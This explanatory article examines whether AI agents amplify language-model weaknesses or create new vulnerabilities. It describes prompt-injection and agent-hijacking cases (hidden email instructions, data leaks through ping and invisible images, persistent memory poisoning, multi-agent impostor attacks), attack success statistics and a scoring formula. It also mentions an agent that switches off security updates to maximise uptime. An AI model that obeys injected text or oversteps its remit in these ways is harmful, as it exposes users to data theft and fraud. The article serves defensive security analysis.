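# Do AI agents amplify the known weaknesses of language models, or create a new class of vulnerability?

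## What changes when a language model can act

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. By itself, it can only produce text. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with software tools and permissions, so that some of what it writes causes an action, such as sending an email, running a program or making a payment. Developers began connecting models to search engines and mailboxes within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. By May 2026, six cyber agencies from five countries were warning that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

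Researchers knew before agents were common that text can trick a language model into doing things its developer and user don't want. They disagree about whether giving the model tools only makes this weakness more harmful or also creates new kinds of weakness. The answer affects which attacks an organisation plans for and which defences it pays for. The US government has held a public consultation on the security of agents.

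### One stream of text

A chatbot's model receives the developer's standing instructions, then the conversation so far, including the user's question, then any web page or document that the surrounding software has fetched. The software joins all of this into a single sequence of tokens, with tags marking where each piece came from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe these tags as a ranking of authority, in which the developer's text outranks the user's and the model should treat fetched material as information, never as instructions.

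Models learn this ranking in training, which teaches them to give some tags more weight than others. Nothing in the model's design enforces it, so it can fail. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the problem to the way a model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

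To measure how far the tags fail, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the tag's effect. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening that included step-by-step reasoning the model had produced. The probe classified this reasoning as the model's own with 85 per cent probability under the correct tags, 83 per cent with every tag removed, and 85 per cent with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words. The result depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the tags. The same measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probe found least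 confusion to 70 per cent where it found most. Probes need access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for closed commercial models, so the mechanism remains an inference for those models.

An earlier study, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), tested nine models and found no dedicated mechanism in any of them for telling instructions from data. Neither rewording the prompts nor retraining produced a model that separated the two reliably and stayed useful.

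Two papers offer proofs that training alone cannot completely stop a model from mistaking untrusted text for trusted instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) considers a system that receives trusted and untrusted text in one stream and identifies commands only by their content. An attacker could then write some text that has a probability above zero of passing for a trusted instruction. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) reaches a similar result for models that turn instructions and data into numbers in the same way, unless something enforces a separation. These results mean that training alone cannot guarantee security, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed, and the probability could be one in a million. They also depend on the model's design, which can change. *ASIDE*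 (2025) gives the same word a different numerical representation when it occurs in data, and reports better, though not guaranteed, separation as a result.

### Code, data and the naming of prompt injection

Older software had a version of the same problem. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in the language SQL. If a programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever name a visitor types, a malicious visitor can include a command in the name, and the database will run it. This attack, called SQL injection, has a proper fix. A parameterised query sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that processors apply the same idea to memory. A "no-execute" bit marks a region as data, and the processor will not run anything stored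 there.

The name "prompt injection" comes from this comparison. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore its directions and print a taunt, which it did, even after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks. The next day the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), because developers were building products by pasting users' text onto their own instructions, just as careless programmers had built SQL commands. He hoped for a parameterised prompt, which would keep instructions separate from input, but one OpenAI model that already took them as separate parameters was vulnerable to the same attack. Days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote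 that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought a parameterised prompt would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build on the architecture language models then used.

A database should never execute a visitor's name as a command, but a user may well want an agent to follow instructions it finds, such as the installation steps in a software project's documentation. Perfectly separating instructions from data would therefore not settle which instructions an agent should follow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this with a web browser, which also runs code from strangers. The browser tracks which site a script came from and restricts what the script can do. Agents currently lack a dependable version of either protection.

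### Jailbreaks, injections and hijacking

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user gives a model to make it do what its makers trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to synthesise a drug. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Willison (2024) objected that people often confuse the two. His definition, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, limits prompt injection to cases where an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. Sources still use the terms differently. The US standards institute NIST classified jailbreaking under "direct prompt injection" in its taxonomy of attacks, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only if it imitates a source with more authority than the user.

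The difference matters in practice because it changes who is harmed. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot attacks the developer's rules through his own conversation. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues) showed that an attacker outside the conversation can target the user. Greshake and colleagues hid instructions in a web page, and Microsoft's Bing Chat followed them when a user had the page open beside it. At the time, Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a page. The researchers named this indirect prompt injection, meaning prompt injection placed in content that the model reads during a task, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool.

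Agent hijacking occurs when an indirect injection makes an agent take a harmful action. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes it as the latest form of an "age-old computer security problem", the lack of a boundary between internal instructions and outside data.

### The parts of an agent

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent this way: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The model chooses each step, and the weakness described above enters through the model. The Australian Signals Directorate says that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of the language models inside them.

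A tool is a function that ordinary software carries out at the model's request, such as searching the web, sending a message or running a command. The model writes the request, and the surrounding program, often called the harness, executes it. Tools let the model's output affect the world. The result of each call is also added to the text the model reads next, and an attacker may have written part of that result. Defenders have an advantage here because each request has to pass through conventional software that can refuse it.

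An agent works in a loop. The harness returns the result of each action to the model, which picks the next one, until the task meets a stopping condition. The agent can base its next ten steps on a mistake before anyone checks its work, whereas a chatbot's user reads each answer before acting on it.

Permissions determine how far those steps can reach. The Directorate gives the example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings although it needs only those of the person asking. Such excess access does no harm while the agent behaves as intended, which is probably why organisations overlook it.

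An agent's short-term memory is the conversation itself, which usually ends with the task. Long-term memory is typically a tool the model uses to write notes and read them in later sessions, so text that enters during one task can remain after that task ends. Some agents also create or consult other agents, so one agent's output becomes another's input. If the second agent trusts the first one's output without checking it, whoever controls the first can influence the second.

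### The confused deputy

The problem of users borrowing a program's authority is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could name a file to receive debugging notes from the compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. That directory also held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for his debugging notes, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

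Hardy could find no faulty line in the code, which had been correct until the operators added the licence. The compiler then held authority from both the customer who ran it and the operators who installed it, and had no way to indicate which it was using for which file. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some customers had legitimate reasons to write there. A command for switching between the two authorities helped until some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no such reference to give the compiler.

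A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority for a person who lacks it. David C thinks this is a better model for prompt injection than SQL injection is, with the reservation that a language model is "inherently confusable". That reservation has some force, because a language model chooses its actions based on a mix of everyone's text and has no specific place where a programmer could fix the problem. Hardy's compiler opened its files at known places in its code, and a programmer could attach the right authority at each.

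### One email, three systems

Suppose an accounts clerk receives an email that appears to come from a supplier. The visible text is a question about a late delivery. The attacker has hidden an instruction below the signature, in white text on a white background, for any AI system that reads the message. The attacker can email the clerk, as anyone can, but has no other access.

The clerk first uses a summariser with no tools, which reads the email and returns a paragraph. If the injection works, the attacker controls that paragraph and might use it to claim that the supplier has changed banks. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to produce false summaries of search results in much this way. The money moves only if the clerk believes the summary and makes the transfer, so the attacker has gained influence over one reader. This assumes that the summariser has no hidden way to send data out,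 but some have one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which the app displayed an invisible image whose web address contained the user's own words. The app loaded the image automatically, which sent those words to the attacker.

If the clerk switches to an assistant that can read the mailbox, consult the address book and send mail, an attacker can use the same hidden text to get copies of other invoices or the login code that arrived a minute ago. The attacker can also make the assistant write to colleagues from the clerk's real address. The clerk doesn't have to believe or click on anything. Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant of this sort on GPT-4, and an injected email made it look up the user's address book and send the injection to the people in it, as a computer worm would. CAISI tested agents built on a Claude model from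 October 2024 and frequently succeeded in hijacking them for tasks such as sending a personalised phishing message to everyone the user was due to meet. David C's rule for the worst case is to imagine that the attacker controls the tools directly.

Finally the clerk gets an agent with long-term memory and a command line, the text interface through which a user can run any program on a computer. The agent can save an attacker's instructions to its memory, so deleting the email that carried them would no longer end the attack. In another mock-up by Greshake and colleagues, the model saved part of an injection to its notes. After a reset it behaved normally until the user asked about the previous conversation. It then read the notes and the injection took effect again, though it only made the model talk like a pirate. The attack on the ChatGPT app used memory in the same way in a real product.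 It planted instructions in the app's memory feature, and the app went on sending the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

An attacker who hijacks an agent with command-line access can control as much of the machine as the agent's permissions allow. One of CAISI's tasks was to download and run a program from an untrusted address. Once that program is running, the attacker no longer needs the model and can proceed with a conventional intrusion. Human approval helps only with the commands that require it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running ping, a routine network test. A researcher used an instruction hidden in a code file to leak secret keys through ping.

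The model can follow the same hidden text for the same reason in all three systems. An agent can also do damage without any hidden text. The Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates because they require a restart.

There are three views on whether agents amplify the known weaknesses of language models or create a new class of vulnerability. They disagree partly about the word "class", but also about substance. The amplification view holds that agents make known weaknesses more likely to be exploited, and more harmful when they are, without adding a new class. The new-class view holds that some agent vulnerabilities come from stored memory, the authority an agent holds, or delegation, which are absent from a model used only for text. The third view holds that the agent itself may be a source of harm, even when no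 attacker has hijacked it and no user is misusing it.

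## The case that agents amplify known weaknesses

Language models can't reliably tell whose instructions they are reading, and on the amplification view, agents inherit this weakness. Tools let an attacker do more with a successful injection, but they don't change why it succeeds. If vulnerabilities with the same cause belong to the same class, then a hijacked agent and a chatbot tricked into writing a false summary have the same vulnerability, though the consequences are worse in the agent.

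Few people dispute that agents inherit the known weaknesses of language models. The claim that tools only amplify those weaknesses could be wrong, because a tool, a memory store or a second agent might itself cause a vulnerability.

### Who makes the argument

Anthropic (2026), replying in March to the US government's consultation on agent security, wrote, "Prompt injection predates agentic AI, but agents amplify the stakes." It explained that a manipulated chatbot gives a bad answer, while a manipulated agent takes a bad action. CAISI takes the same view, calling hijacking an "age-old computer security problem". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, treats data theft through agents as another example of prompt injection, which he had named three years earlier.

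Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, tested an attack on coding agents that check other people's code for security problems, a use that AI companies advertise. They planted instructions in the code, and the agent ran malicious commands on the machine of the user who had asked for the check. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, which dates the work to 8 July 2026, the attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with three different models and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Milanov and Khlaaf attribute it to the models' "existing weaknesses" and believe that nobody can fix these in the models themselves. Their proof of concept shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

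Neither Anthropic nor AI Now claims that every threat to agents is an amplified version of a known weakness. Anthropic describes some other threats to agents as "entirely new" but doesn't make clear which ones. AI Now writes of "new and unique opportunities" for attackers, though these may only be new ways to exploit an old flaw. Agents could both amplify prompt injection and have vulnerabilities of their own, and Microsoft sorts agent failures into novel and existing ones.

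### More places to inject

A chatbot with no tools reads what its user types or pastes. An agent might read forty web pages and a mailbox during one task, and an attacker could have written part of any of them. Anthropic points out that every added tool gives attackers another way in and a task with many steps has many points where an injection can enter.

The more planted text an agent reads, the more likely an attack is to succeed, even if the model is no easier to fool each time. Suppose an attacker has planted text at 100 points that an agent will read, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of working. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In general, if each of *n* independent injections works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

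This calculation assumes hostile text at all 100 points. Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so *n* should be the number of planted texts, not the number of documents. The calculation also assumes that the outcomes are independent. If the attacker plants the same text everywhere, a model that resists it once will probably resist it again, and the total probability could stay much closer to 1 per cent.

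Attacks may also succeed more often through tool results than through the user's own messages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time. Indirect injections succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time on average, about 75 times as often. The two tests used different attacks, so the route of attack may not explain the whole gap, but agents constantly read the kind of text that can carry indirect injections.

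### More attempts

An attacker whose email fails can send another one. Even the same email might work the second time, because a language model's output varies from run to run. In an experiment published in January 2025, CAISI measured the effects of both better attacks and repeated attempts.

CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Each scenario gives the agent an ordinary task from a user and hides a malicious task in the data the agent will read. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. CAISI tested agents that used Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which at the time was among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. It also fixed bugs in the scenarios and added its own malicious tasks.

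The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on a random selection of the workspace tasks and testing them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings without being adapted, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the system the agent works in.

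The jump from 11 to 81 per cent suggests that the model had learned to resist familiar attacks while the underlying weakness remained, which fits the amplification view. But CAISI tested only agents and didn't compare them with a text-only version of the same model, so the experiment can't show how much of the 81 per cent comes from the model and how much from the agent around it.

To study the effect of repeated attempts, CAISI used five malicious tasks. The mildest was to send an innocuous email to a stranger. Three others were to run a malicious script, forward a login code, and send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day. In the most elaborate, the agent had to email the user's five largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. The average success rate rose from 57 per cent after one attempt at each task to 80 per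 cent after 25.

That increase is large, but much smaller than the formula predicts. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be 0.43 to the power of 25, or less than one in a billion, and the average would have reached almost 100 per cent. The tasks therefore can't all have been equally easy. For example, if attacks succeeded 71 per cent of the time on four tasks and never on a fifth, the average would be 57 per cent after one attempt and 80 per cent after 25. CAISI's actual results were less tidy, but success rates on some tasks were far above the average and on others far below it. Attacks rarely succeeded in stealing large amounts of data, but they often succeeded in running the malicious script, which is one of the most damaging tasks on the list.

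Tests of newer models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface as an agent. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, relays a comparison of models from July 2026. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

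| Model and source | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Schneier) | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
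| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier) | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The tests differ too much to compare all the rows of the table with one another, but in every row attackers succeeded more often with repeated attempts than with a single one, though less often than the formula predicts. Repeated attempts quickly break the weak targets, leaving the harder ones. Multiplying up a single-attempt rate therefore overestimates the danger, while relying on that rate alone underestimates it, by a factor of 13 for Opus 4.5.

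VentureBeat also reports that 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment all failed, even without safeguards. On a graphical interface, attacks on the same model succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. So the environment can affect how often an attack succeeds, as well as how much harm it does. Someone who holds the amplification view can accept this, since a graphical interface may make the same flaw easier for hostile text to exploit. But they can't then say that tools only increase the harm a successful attack can do.

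### What happens when the model improves

If the flaw lies in the model, a better model should make every agent that uses it safer. Schneier's figures support this. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. A tenfold difference between models on one benchmark is hard to explain unless much of the weakness is in the model. If each of the 100 planted texts in the earlier example succeeded at Opus 5's rate of 0.2 per cent, the attacker would have about an 18 per cent chance of success instead of 63 per cent.

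Some recent attack success rates are lower still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that an automated check, which reviews the coding agent's actions and blocks risky ones, would replace most requests for human approval. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, had made 720 indirect prompt injection attempts against agents with this check, and none succeeded.

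If the attempts were independent and typical of what attackers would do, zero successes in 720 could still mean a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. For 129 scenarios, the corresponding limit is about 2.3 per cent. Real attackers also don't limit themselves to typical attempts. Willison, who has long held that 99 per cent is a failing grade in security because an adversary will find the remaining 1 per cent, asked for independent confirmation. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported an attack on the new mode by the researcher Johann Rehberger, who claimed it worked 80 per cent of the time.

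As in CAISI's experiment, one set of attacks rarely succeeded, but an attack designed for the target often did. This is a reason to doubt that the flaw is gone, but not that models have become harder to fool.

### More harm, for longer

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the best-known account of how tools increase the harm from a successful injection. An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. Each of these is ordinary on its own. An agent that reads hostile web pages but has no access to private data has nothing to leak, and an attacker has no way to reach an agent that never reads outside content, even if it has private data and can send messages.

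A mailbox supplies the first two, since it contains private messages and anyone can send mail to it. Willison also cites a connector to GitHub, the site where many programmers store their code, that supplied all three. Through it, an agent could read public bug reports that anyone can file, look into the user's private projects, and publish changes where an outsider could see them. More often, users assemble the trifecta themselves by installing tools from different suppliers, so no single supplier can notice the combination.

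The trifecta supports the amplification view because removing any one of its capabilities stops the data theft, even though the model remains just as easy to fool. Willison found that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the data leaks he had collected, usually by blocking the channel that sent the data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, available since June 2026, restricts the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that injections can still reach the model in this mode and affect its answers.

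It covers only theft, however, and the harm from an injection depends on everything the agent is allowed to do. In AI Now's demonstration, the attack needed no private data or channel for sending it, only hostile code for the agent to read and permission for the agent to run commands. In a separate post about its browser extension, Anthropic lists actions that an attacker who gains influence over a browser agent could take, such as filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files.

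Memory makes the harm last longer, because an agent can save an attacker's text and act on it in later sessions. Anthropic warns in its filing that this may be difficult to catch. Any filter on incoming text checked it weeks earlier, and the eventual action looks like normal reasoning from the agent's trusted notes. On the amplification view, this is still one successful injection, but it now affects every later session that uses the note.

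Anthropic adds that an agent can corrupt its own memory without any attacker, by recording a mistaken guess and treating it as settled. This involves no injection, but it could still count as amplifying a different known weakness, the tendency of language models to state false things confidently. The argument then depends on a much looser definition of the known weaknesses.

Anthropic based its list of threats on its own research and test attacks, not on observed incidents, so the list doesn't show how much of this harm has happened. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that most attackers still earned more from phishing and ransomware than they would from attacking agents. It expects that to change as companies give agents more access.

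### A formula for amplification

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has tried to quantify amplification. Its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) treats an agent's abilities as a "force multiplier" for technical flaws. The latest version, 0.8, came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

The calculation starts from a flaw's score under CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities, which runs from 0 to 10. It then adds an uplift for the agent:

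```
uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
AIVSS  = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor
```

To calculate the factor sum, an assessor scores ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds the scores. The features are autonomy, tools, use of natural language, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, long-term memory, ability to change identity, contact with other agents and ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

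In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate results, and monitoring doesn't detect the change. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and the direct damage small. The assistant scores 1 for language, context, unpredictability, opacity, memory and self-modification, 0.5 for autonomy and 0 for the rest, for a total of 6.5. The uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98. With no effective defences the final score is 7.1, which raises the flaw from low to high severity. Strong defences would reduce the score to 4.7, or medium severity.

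The example is odd support for the idea that tools amplify weaknesses, since the assistant scores 0 for tools. Some of the increase also comes from features that an ordinary chatbot has. By OWASP's definitions, a chatbot that only answers questions could get 0.5 for language, 0.5 for remembering the current conversation, and 1 each for unpredictability and opacity. Those points would raise the same flaw's score from 2.1 to 4.4, nearly half of the increase, without an agent.

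The formula fills part of the gap between the flaw's CVSS score and 10, so a severe flaw gains little (one of OWASP's cases goes from 9.4 to 9.9) and a trivial one gains a lot. If the CVSS score were 0, the same assistant would still score 6.3, whereas a true multiplier would leave it at 0. Despite its description, AIVSS therefore assigns some risk to the agent itself, even when there is no flaw to amplify, which is closer to the rival views. OWASP likewise advises organisations to restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw when the uplift is much larger than the original score.

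The scores are also structured judgements, not measurements. All ten features count equally for every flaw. OWASP describes the limit of 0.67 as provisional until organisations report how well their defences work, and warns users not to average the scores or read much into the decimals.

### Can zero be amplified?

A text-only model can't send money, so there is no existing ability to amplify. Critics of the amplification view can therefore argue that an agent that makes payments has gained a new ability, and that "amplification" is the wrong word for it.

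Proponents of the amplification view reply that the attacker already controlled the model's output before it had tools. The accounts clerk's summariser could not make payments, but its false claim about a supplier's bank could still lead the clerk to make one.

Suppose that one injection in 100 works, that the clerk acts on one false summary in 20, and that a fraudulent payment costs the firm $10,000. The average loss per malicious email is $5. If the firm replaces the summariser with an agent that can pay invoices and acts on every injection that works, the average loss rises to $100. The attacker's text and the model's mistake are unchanged, but the loss is 20 times as large because the clerk no longer decides whether to pay. The agent amplifies an expected loss from manipulated output that already existed with the summariser.

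The history of chat products also makes the zero doubtful, because many deployed chatbots had some power to act before anyone called them agents. Willison's list of reported data leaks begins with ChatGPT in April 2023 and includes Google Bard, Amazon Q and Slack. A common version of the attack is the image trick that worked on the ChatGPT app for macOS. The model only writes text, and the software around it makes the network request, though no one designed that software as a tool for sending messages.

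The reply works for hijacked payments and stolen data, because a manipulated answer could have led to the same loss, though more slowly and less certainly. It fails when a manipulated answer could not have led to the same harm. For example, a model with no stored notes can't follow an instruction it read last week, and a model that works alone can't pass a false message to another agent that trusts it.

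## The case that agents create vulnerabilities of their own

On the new-class view, connecting a model to tools, memory and other agents can create a vulnerability even when each part works as intended. Hardy's compiler is a precedent, because it was vulnerable even though no line of its code was faulty.

The claim that agents create vulnerabilities of their own requires a cause that is absent from a model used only for text, not just new kinds of harm. One way to check for such a cause is to imagine a model that never mistakes outside text for an instruction. If an attack would still work on an agent built on that model, it doesn't depend on prompt injection, though it may depend on another known weakness, such as believing false statements.

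### What Microsoft counted as novel

In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, which looks for faults in AI systems by attacking them, published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail. The team drew on its tests of Microsoft's agents and interviews with outside practitioners. It called a failure "novel" if it was unique to agents and had not been observed in other generative AI. An "existing" failure had already occurred in other AI systems but was more likely or more harmful in agents.

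*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, the accompanying whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists ten novel failures and 17 existing ones. It separates security failures, which let someone subvert the system, from safety failures, which harm users or society.

| | Novel | Existing |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Taking over an agent; adding a malicious agent; impersonating an agent; manipulating the flow of work between agents; corrupting the process that creates agents; jailbreaks that several agents assemble between them | Memory poisoning and theft; poisoned knowledge bases; indirect prompt injection; bypassing human approval; compromised or malicious tools; incorrect permissions; exhausted resources; insufficient isolation; excessive agency; losing track of where data came from |
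| Safety | Harmful content in messages between agents; unequal service to different users; loss of an organisation's knowledge; putting a goal ahead of people's safety | Poor transparency and accountability; users' unhealthy attachment to agents; amplified bias; agents posing as people; consent without enough information; false statements; misread instructions |

Bryan and colleagues expect all six novel security failures to occur in systems with several agents. In one of their scenarios, the attacker adds an agent called "security_agent" to a system that already has one of that name, and the system sends the original agent's work to the impostor. In another, the attacker makes an agent end its output with the word STOP, which the surrounding software treats as a command to halt, so the remaining agents never run. An attacker might also write a prompt that looks harmless when it enters the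 system but that the second-to-last agent turns into a complete jailbreak for the last one. A filter that checks incoming text for known jailbreaks would miss it.

These attacks need more than one agent, but their causes look familiar. Programs have long relied on names that anyone could copy, and the STOP attack works because ordinary output is also treated as a control signal. Microsoft's test for novelty is based on where people have seen a failure, so a failure can pass even if programmers have known its cause for decades.

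The whitepaper also classifies memory poisoning as "existing", because a few AI systems already had memory. This complicates the case for a new class of vulnerability, in which memory is a common example. The classification depends on what counts as an agent, since a chatbot that saves notes about its user already has one of an agent's parts.

In June 2026 a second version added seven failure modes. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* explains that agent software had spread faster than the security community was ready for. One example was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant launched in January 2026, in which an early audit found 512 vulnerabilities. The additions are:

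- compromised supply chains for agent components
- hijacking of an agent's goal by instructions that look like part of its task
- false claims of authority between agents
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen
- contamination of a long session
- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard way to connect models to outside tools
- disclosure of an agent's inner workings

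The last of these fits the amplification view, because the same leak is more useful to an attacker when it comes from an agent. When a chatbot reveals its hidden instructions, the damage is mostly to its maker's reputation. An agent that does so may reveal the names of its tools and what triggers a request for human approval. Microsoft's testers often got such details just by asking.

The revision also reports on a year of red-team attacks on working agents. The testers exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other failure, and indirect prompt injection remained their most reliable way in. The 2025 version classed both as "existing". Microsoft publishes no counts, and the testers chose what to attack. Still, the findings suggest that many attacks on agents begin with a known weakness. This is compatible with the new-class view if the later steps of an attack depend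 on flaws of their own.

### Text that acts as code

*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such flaws. They wrote it for Perplexity, which sells AI agents, in reply to the same US consultation that Anthropic answered.

The argument starts from the fact that computers keep programs and data in the same memory. Each kind of computing platform has needed its own way to stop data from acting as code. Desktop systems mostly trust installed programs and guard against hostile data from the internet. Phones have to run apps from unknown developers, so they confine each app and require the user's permission before it uses sensitive functions.

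An agent's prompt acts partly as code, because its wording affects which tools the agent uses. The agent also generates text as it runs, and this text becomes part of its next prompt, so developers can't inspect the whole prompt beforehand.

The agent also chooses its steps as it works. A conventional invoicing program might follow a fixed procedure of reading an invoice, matching it to an order and queuing the payment, so a tester can check each path through it. An agent told to clear a backlog of invoices might search the mailbox, log in to a supplier's website or ask another agent for help. With ten tools and five steps, there are 100,000 (10⁵) possible sequences of tools, before counting the different requests the agent could make with each tool. Broad permissions are most dangerous when the agent chooses its own steps, because nobody can list everything it might do with them.

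Li and colleagues' third argument is that existing security mechanisms were designed for human users. Desktop systems give people enough access to do serious damage. This has been tolerable because most people act in good faith, the threat of being caught deters many of the rest, and people work slowly. Browsers keep websites apart but rely on the user to judge the risk of many actions that cross between sites. When an agent operates the browser, the safeguard still works as designed, but the assumption that a person is judging the risk no longer holds.

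This vulnerability seems to come from combining the model with the browser, since neither has to change for it to appear. An agent may choose its steps after reading a stranger's text. This distinguishes it from scripts, which have acted with their users' authority at machine speed for decades but follow steps that a programmer wrote in advance.

Li and colleagues call agents the "latest and perhaps most severe instance" of a recurring problem, but they also warn against blaming everything on the model. In one of the OpenClaw attacks they cite, a single click let an attacker run code on the user's machine, and the model's behaviour played no part.

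In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of research on agent security, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) attribute both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection primarily to the failure to separate instructions from data. They name other primary causes for failures in calling tools and for malicious information that spreads between agents, and say that confusing instructions with data makes these problems worse. On their account, the model's known weakness amplifies the agent's flaw in these cases, which is the reverse of the amplification view. Their classification is a judgement about the literature, so other researchers could assign the causes differently.

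### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning requires an agent that saves information for later use and an attacker who can influence what it saves. Bryan and colleagues demonstrated the attack on an email assistant built with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant could decide what to store in its memory and when to consult it.

In one experiment, an attacker emailed an AI assistant an instruction to forward future messages about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant stored the instruction. When ten relevant emails arrived, it forwarded four and answered the other six without checking its memory. The researchers then changed its standing instructions to encourage it to check, and the attack's success rate rose to over 80 per cent. The assistant handled unrelated emails normally throughout, so the attack could not be detected from its other work.

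A developer might make the same change just to get better answers. The change doubled the attacker's success with the same underlying model, which shows that the design of the memory itself affects how vulnerable an agent is. However, the test was small and used one model from 2024.

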